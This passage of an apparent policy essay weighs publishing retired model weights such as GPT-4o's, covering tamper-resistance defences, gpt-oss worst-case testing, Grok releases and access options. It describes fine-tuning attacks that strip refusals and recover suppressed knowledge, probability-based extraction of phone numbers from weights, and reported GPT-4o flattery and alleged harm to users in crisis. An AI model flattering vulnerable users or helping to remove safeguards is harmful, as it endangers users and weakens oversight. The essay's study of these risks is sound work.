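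Removing only some of the hazardous text from training data may achieve little. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had made no such cut.

### Training the weights to resist changes

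A developer can also train a finished model to withstand tampering. Some methods simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights to make those attacks less effective. Others disrupt the model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up.

These defences have a poor record. Their inventors often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, even the best failed within several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

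O'Brien and colleagues applied one of these methods, circuit breaking, to their own unfiltered model. Before any tampering, circuit breaking suppressed the model's knowledge of biology about as well as filtering did. But ordinary training on Wikipedia articles not chosen for their biology quickly undid the suppression, so the method had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it. The same training had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biology.

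The other defence had one advantage over filtering, in that it made models worse at using a dangerous passage in the prompt. Models with both defences did best overall, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with such a passage.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with a good reason to use it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but training a large model twice is very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both from a single training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.

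They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in and h_out are the numbers entering and leaving this part of the layer, E₁ is the main network, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the rest of the model learns from them only about half the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users.

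In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code. They added 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They measured what each model knew by how well it predicted new text on a subject:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training

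A ratio of 1 means the model predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model does, and a lower ratio means it has lost more of its virology knowledge.

Deleting modules worked about as well as filtering, which cost five times as much because it required five separate models to cover the same combinations of subjects. When only half the training text had subject labels, deleting modules worked better: its ratio on the deleted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

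General skill with language helps a model predict any text, so the ratio can't fall to zero even for a subject the developer has deleted. This helps explain a ratio as high as 0.60. Encouragingly, in tests with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio for deleted subjects fell as the models got larger.

The attack in these tests was much weaker than the one on the filtered models. Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from the deleted subject, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect someone with more text or computing power could recover part of the knowledge. The deletion method may also fail when a dangerous subject overlaps heavily with a useful one. The largest model they tested had less than 1/500 as many parameters as Kimi K3.

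They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar method for models built from many experts, such as K3. Before release, the developer removes the experts that contain hazardous knowledge. The researchers found that this knowledge did not return to the rest of the model during the developer's later training, though training by an attacker would be a harder test.

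### Estimating the worst case before release

Any safeguard in the weights might fail, so a developer needs to know what its model could do without it. OpenAI tried to find out before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acted as an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

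Researchers first trained a model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and separately at hacking exercises.

Testing only the version a developer plans to release can be misleading. On one set of written questions about biological threats, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the retraining it scored higher than human experts.

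Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, and with open models that anyone could already download.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
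| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Worse | Clearly better |

The retrained model also performed worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk in both subjects, and these results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not retrain the other open models in the same way. But an attacker might find a better method than OpenAI did, so a test like this can't establish an upper limit on what attackers could achieve. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

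Other developers have been slow to follow. The August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still named gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported such a test before release. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.AI (the developer of GLM-5.3) and the safety organisation Concordia AI, called these tests a necessary step. It would allow full publication only if the risk remained broadly acceptable after someone had maliciously altered the model.

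Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages: vetted security partners examined it first, then customers got access through the API, and finally the company published the weights. A staged release gives a developer time to find faults while it can still withhold the weights, but early users will learn what an attacker could do only if they try to break the safeguards.

### What this means for retired models

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists 16 unsolved problems. It is unclear how well filtering works across languages, or for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Researchers have no standard set of attacks for testing a model, and a defence that survives one attack can fail against another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls rigorous worst-case estimates an open problem. Altered models are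 also hard to trace, because fine-tuning or quantisation can erase the hidden marks that identify their origin.

Developers also publish little about the safeguards they use. Among ten widely downloaded language models from 2025, the documents for six mentioned keeping unsafe material out of training, and none mentioned training the weights to resist tampering. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

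Most of these measures cannot be applied to a retired model, because a developer has to filter the data or add modules during training. If OpenAI retrained GPT-4o on filtered text, the result would be a different model. OpenAI could try to make the existing weights resist tampering, but this is the least reliable of the three approaches and could change the behaviour that people want to preserve.

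GPT-4o has some protection from its original training, because OpenAI filtered material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the data. OpenAI later reused those filters for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues did not measure the effect of the filters alone.

Publishing an old model might also weaken its developer's current products. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to study open weights to find flaws in similar closed models. This could matter for GPT-4o, which is similar to the model behind ChatGPT's voice and image features.

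A developer considering publication should therefore assume that people will remove the old model's refusals. Before publishing, it should retrain a copy as an attacker would and test what that copy can do. Many old models may pass this test because they aren't capable enough to help an attacker much. An attacker could train one further, but would usually do better to start with a stronger open model.

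## Publishing a model after it has been replaced

As a compromise, many campaigners propose that a company keep a model closed while selling it, then publish the weights once a newer model has replaced it. *Save GPT-4o* asks for roughly this, with GPT-4o released as a "legacy model" for non-commercial research under "appropriate safety measures" that it doesn't describe. It cites Anthropic's promise to preserve weights as a precedent, although Anthropic has never agreed to publish any.

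Supporters of delayed release assume that the old model no longer earns much, that people can already download something at least as capable, and that the remaining risk is small. The availability of capable open models supports the last assumption only for harms that depend on a model's ability. An old model may also flatter a lonely user or repeat a stranger's phone number, and another model's high test score doesn't show whether the old model will do either.

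### What xAI published and what it promised

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has come closest to practising delayed release. Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*, cites its releases as proof that OpenAI could publish GPT-4o.

| | Grok-1 | Grok 2 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 17 March 2024 | August 2025 | Apparently not by late November 2026 |
| Age | 5 months after initial training ended | About a year after launch | 21 months after launch |
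| Place in xAI's range | Still in use | Replaced by Grok 3, then Grok 4 | Replaced by Grok 4 in July 2025 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | xAI's own | None yet |

Grok-1 is a poor precedent for publishing a model after it has been replaced, because xAI's chatbot still ran on it when the company published the weights. xAI announced its successor 12 days later. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) also describes the file as the raw base model, with no fine-tuning for dialogue, so someone who liked the chatbot couldn't have recovered it from that file.

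Grok 2, which Musk called Grok 2.5, fits the proposal much better. When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it would open Grok 2 once the new model was stable, probably within a few months, according to Tweakers' *xAI brengt AI-model Grok 3 uit voor betalende abonnees*. xAI did so about six months later, and this time it published the finished chat model.

Grok 2's licence is more restrictive than Apache 2.0. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model with its weights* reports that research and non-commercial use are free, but that commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines and nobody may use the model to develop or train other large models. The European Open Source AI Index found no base weights or training code for Grok 2.

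Few people could run xAI's Grok 2 at home. Its download page lists a size of about 500 gigabytes and a requirement of eight chips with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips can't hold the full file, so the recommended command reduces each weight to eight bits as it loads. The page shows 7,813 downloads in a month, but none of the commercial hosts that work with Hugging Face offers the model, and 92 people have asked for one to do so. Most of the people who signed petitions for GPT-4o would gain little from a similar release unless a host offered the model.

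Musk also promised that Grok 3 would follow within about six months, as Jiang reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Two weeks before that deadline, he answered "Yes" to a user who asked whether xAI would release it, according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). At the end of April, during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI had opened its advanced versions of Grok. He replied, "No, but it will," according to The Verge's *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*. By late November the release was about nine months overdue.

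xAI's record therefore supports Damore's claim that size is no technical barrier. It doesn't show that delayed release is free, because nobody outside xAI knows whether the company lost sales. It does show how little a date in a social media post is worth, since a company that misses one loses only goodwill.

### What GPT-4o is still worth to OpenAI

GPT-4o is no longer competitive for ordinary work. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-4o (Nov '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists OpenAI's prices as $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) lists the host Novita's February 2026 prices for Z.AI's open model GLM-5 as $1 and $3.20. Customers who still pay more for GPT-4o presumably want that particular model, because they have built software around it or feel attached to it. They are also the customers most likely to switch to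 free copies if OpenAI published the weights, but OpenAI has chosen to give up their business anyway.

Protecting the methods behind GPT-4o is a better commercial reason for refusing to publish its weights. Anyone with the weights could see how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how its attention works. OpenAI guards such details closely. In 2024, outside researchers worked out the width of a GPT-3.5 model's layers from its API replies, and OpenAI asked them not to publish the number.

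Publishing GPT-4o's weights would not reveal its training text or training recipe. OpenAI has already published the model's tokenizer, and rivals can study a more recent OpenAI design in its open model, gpt-oss. The remaining secrets in GPT-4o are therefore probably worth less each year, though OpenAI could reasonably wait until it has also replaced the related voice and image features in ChatGPT. If OpenAI gave that reason, campaigners would at least know what had to happen before a release.

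### GPT-4o beside the open models of February 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten tests covering professional tasks, programming, science questions and factual reliability into an Intelligence Index. The company published GLM-5's score two days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives scores for several rival models.

| Model | Weights | Score |
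|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 51 |
| GLM-5 | Open | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 47 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | Closed | 17 |

GPT-4o's score may come from a slightly different version of the index, and Artificial Analysis has elsewhere given it a score of 8. Either way, it was more than thirty points behind GLM-5, which anyone could download under the MIT licence. Unlike GPT-4o, GLM-5 reasons at length before it replies. That would make the comparison unfair as a test of conversation, but a criminal choosing a tool would use the reasoning.

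These scores make it unlikely that releasing GPT-4o's weights would add much to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons, but they don't cover speech. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the tester's voice, an ability that fraudsters could use. Releasing text-only weights, as the #keep4o coalition requests, would avoid most of this problem. However, one network handles GPT-4o's text, images and sound, so OpenAI would have to separate the parts and check that nobody could easily restore the ones it removed.

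### Flattery, dependence and the lawsuits

None of the ten tests measures whether a model flatters people, encourages them to depend on it or notices when they are in danger. Some firm evidence on these points comes from the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew, GPT-4o's weaker crisis scores in the tests by Keeman and Keeman, and OpenAI's acknowledgement in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

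The most serious claims are still allegations. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that responses from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It argues that Adam violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that the model's responses urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

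Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs. No court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o caused any of these deaths.

The number of suicides among ChatGPT users can't show whether the model contributed to them. Worldwide, about nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. Their conversations are much better evidence, because they can show whether the model steered a particular person away from help. An expert could also run the same version of the model to see whether it did so regularly, and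 courts can arrange this without making the weights public.

Publication would also remove the safeguards that OpenAI runs on its own servers. Campaigners could answer that people can already download an open model and instruct it to be as flattering as they like. That is a fair point about new users choosing a companion, but it is much less convincing for the people who want GPT-4o back, because they complain that no other model can replace it. If GPT-4o is irreplaceable to them, publishing it would add both the qualities they miss and its faults to what they can already download.

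Publishing the model would also restore whatever good it did. Damore writes that GPT-4o eased users' insomnia and helped them turn grief into writing. She calls these changes measurable but gives no measurements. Nobody has a good estimate of how many people GPT-4o helped or harmed, or of whether the two groups overlap. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer keeping the model available in a way that someone can stop.

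A company could put GPT-4o into a commercial companion app for teenagers under Apache 2.0, the licence the opensource4o coalition wants. The non-commercial licence that signers of *Save GPT-4o* prefer would forbid this, but not a free app offered by an enthusiast.

### Personal data in the weights

A model can memorise names, addresses and phone numbers from its training text. In 2023, researchers spent about $200 querying ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text, some with people's contact details. OpenAI says it filtered GPT-4o's training data to reduce personal information, but some may remain.

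Someone with the weights could search more thoroughly than someone with API access. The model can be used to calculate the probability of any text, so an attacker could write "Her phone number is", try thousands of possible endings and see which one the model gives an unusually high probability. The attacker wouldn't need permission, and no company would notice the repeated attempts.

Damore says critics suspect OpenAI of withholding the weights because they would reveal how much of GPT-4o's appeal came from users' conversations. The weights would be poor evidence of that, since they don't record which text produced which number. But if the critics are right about the training, it is a reason for caution about publishing the weights. OpenAI trains on the chats of ordinary ChatGPT users unless they opt out, and people told GPT-4o very private things. If a user asked for those details to be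 erased after publication, OpenAI could not remove them from the copies on other people's disks.

Age doesn't solve this problem, because a home address may stay accurate for decades. Before deciding whether to publish the model, OpenAI could have specialists try to extract personal details from it, ideally with the methods an attacker would use. If they found many, further training might suppress them, but it would also alter the model that people wanted to preserve.

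### Why age settles little for a dangerous model

A retired model doesn't become safe to publish just because open models beat it on a general index. Suppose Anthropic retires Claude Mythos 5, which it has made available only to vetted organisations, and campaigners ask for the weights three years later. Open models would probably beat it on such an index by then, given that Epoch AI puts their average lag in early 2026 at four months.

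The developers of the newer models might have kept dangerous biology out of their training data. The old model could then be far behind in programming and general knowledge and still be the most useful one available to somebody trying to make a virus. Anthropic would have to compare the old model with open models on the dangerous tasks themselves, using a copy deliberately retrained for harm.

Some risks could grow as a model ages. Hardware gets cheaper, so a model that needs a rack of data-centre chips today may later run on a desktop computer, and more people could then misuse it. Programmers also find better ways to connect old models to tools. The same changes would apply to existing open models, so the risk added by publishing another might not rise, but Anthropic couldn't assume that test results from the year of the model's release were still valid.

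Delaying a model's release helps only if people use the time to fix the software flaws it could exploit and prepare for the diseases it could help someone make. Releasing such a model on a fixed date is therefore a bad rule, though it might be tolerable for many ordinary chatbots.

### Options short of immediate publication

If a developer won't publish an old model now, it can still let researchers study the model, license another organisation to run it, or promise to publish it if it passes an agreed test.

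| Arrangement | Who gains access | Who can stop misuse | Campaign demands it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised research access | Approved researchers | Whoever runs the machines | Study of the model, including its internal activity |
| Licensed outside host | Customers the host accepts | The host, and the developer through the contract | Continued access, including for people who can't write code |
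| Release after a fixed test | Anyone with suitable hardware or a willing host | Nobody, once copies spread | Publication and independence from the developer |

Under supervised access, researchers send their experiments to machines that hold the weights and get back the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, already does this with large open models, so the technique works. The weights have to stay on those machines because downloaded copies can leak. In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download its first LLaMA model, and someone posted the files publicly about a week later.

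The host also has to limit which measurements researchers can take away. A layer that computes Wx + b from 10,000 incoming numbers has 10,001 unknowns for each number it produces. Someone who saw its exact inputs and outputs for 10,001 suitable examples could, in principle, solve for every weight in the layer. Staff could prevent this by releasing summaries and charts but limiting raw data, much as statistical agencies check what researchers take from confidential census records.

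Supervised access would add very little risk, but it wouldn't help people who just want to talk to GPT-4o.

A licensed host could serve them. Amazon and Google already run Claude models for Anthropic, and OpenAI could make a similar contract with a company or charity willing to keep running GPT-4o. The contract could require age checks, crisis monitoring and a fixed version of the model. Keeping one copy loaded might cost $300,000 to $1 million a year if GPT-4o needs about as much hardware as the earlier estimate for Claude Opus 3. About 1,250 to 4,200 subscribers paying $20 a month would cover that, not counting staff, safeguards and extra capacity for busy periods. The largest petition has nearly 24,000 signatures, so the idea may be affordable.

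Under this arrangement, though, a host whose only customers are people attached to one model earns more if they stay attached. A charity with no stake in subscriptions would be a better host than a companion-app company, and an outside clinician should be able to see how the host handles crises. OpenAI would also want the host to share the cost of any lawsuits. Campaigners would still depend on a contract that could end. Anthropic serves Opus 3 itself rather than through an outside host, but its users could also lose access.

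Releasing a model after it passes a fixed test would preserve it more permanently. The developer would announce the conditions while the model was still on sale. An independent evaluator would retrain a copy for harmful purposes, compare it with the best open models, try to extract personal data, and test how the original responds to people in distress. The rules would have to cover an inconclusive result, or the developer could delay release indefinitely by asking for more studies. An escrow agent could hold the weights and publish them if the model passed, which would prevent a repeat of what happened with Grok 3.

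OpenAI has delayed publishing a model before, but without setting a test the model had to pass. It announced GPT-2 in February 2019, released smaller versions first and published the largest that November. The delay gave people time to look for misuse, and waiting to publish GPT-4o would give them time to look for misuse of its hacking ability. Waiting can't improve how GPT-4o treats a person in crisis, because the weights don't change in storage. If GPT-4o failed the part of the test that covers such treatment, OpenAI would do better to offer it to researchers or a closely supervised host than to schedule another test for next year.
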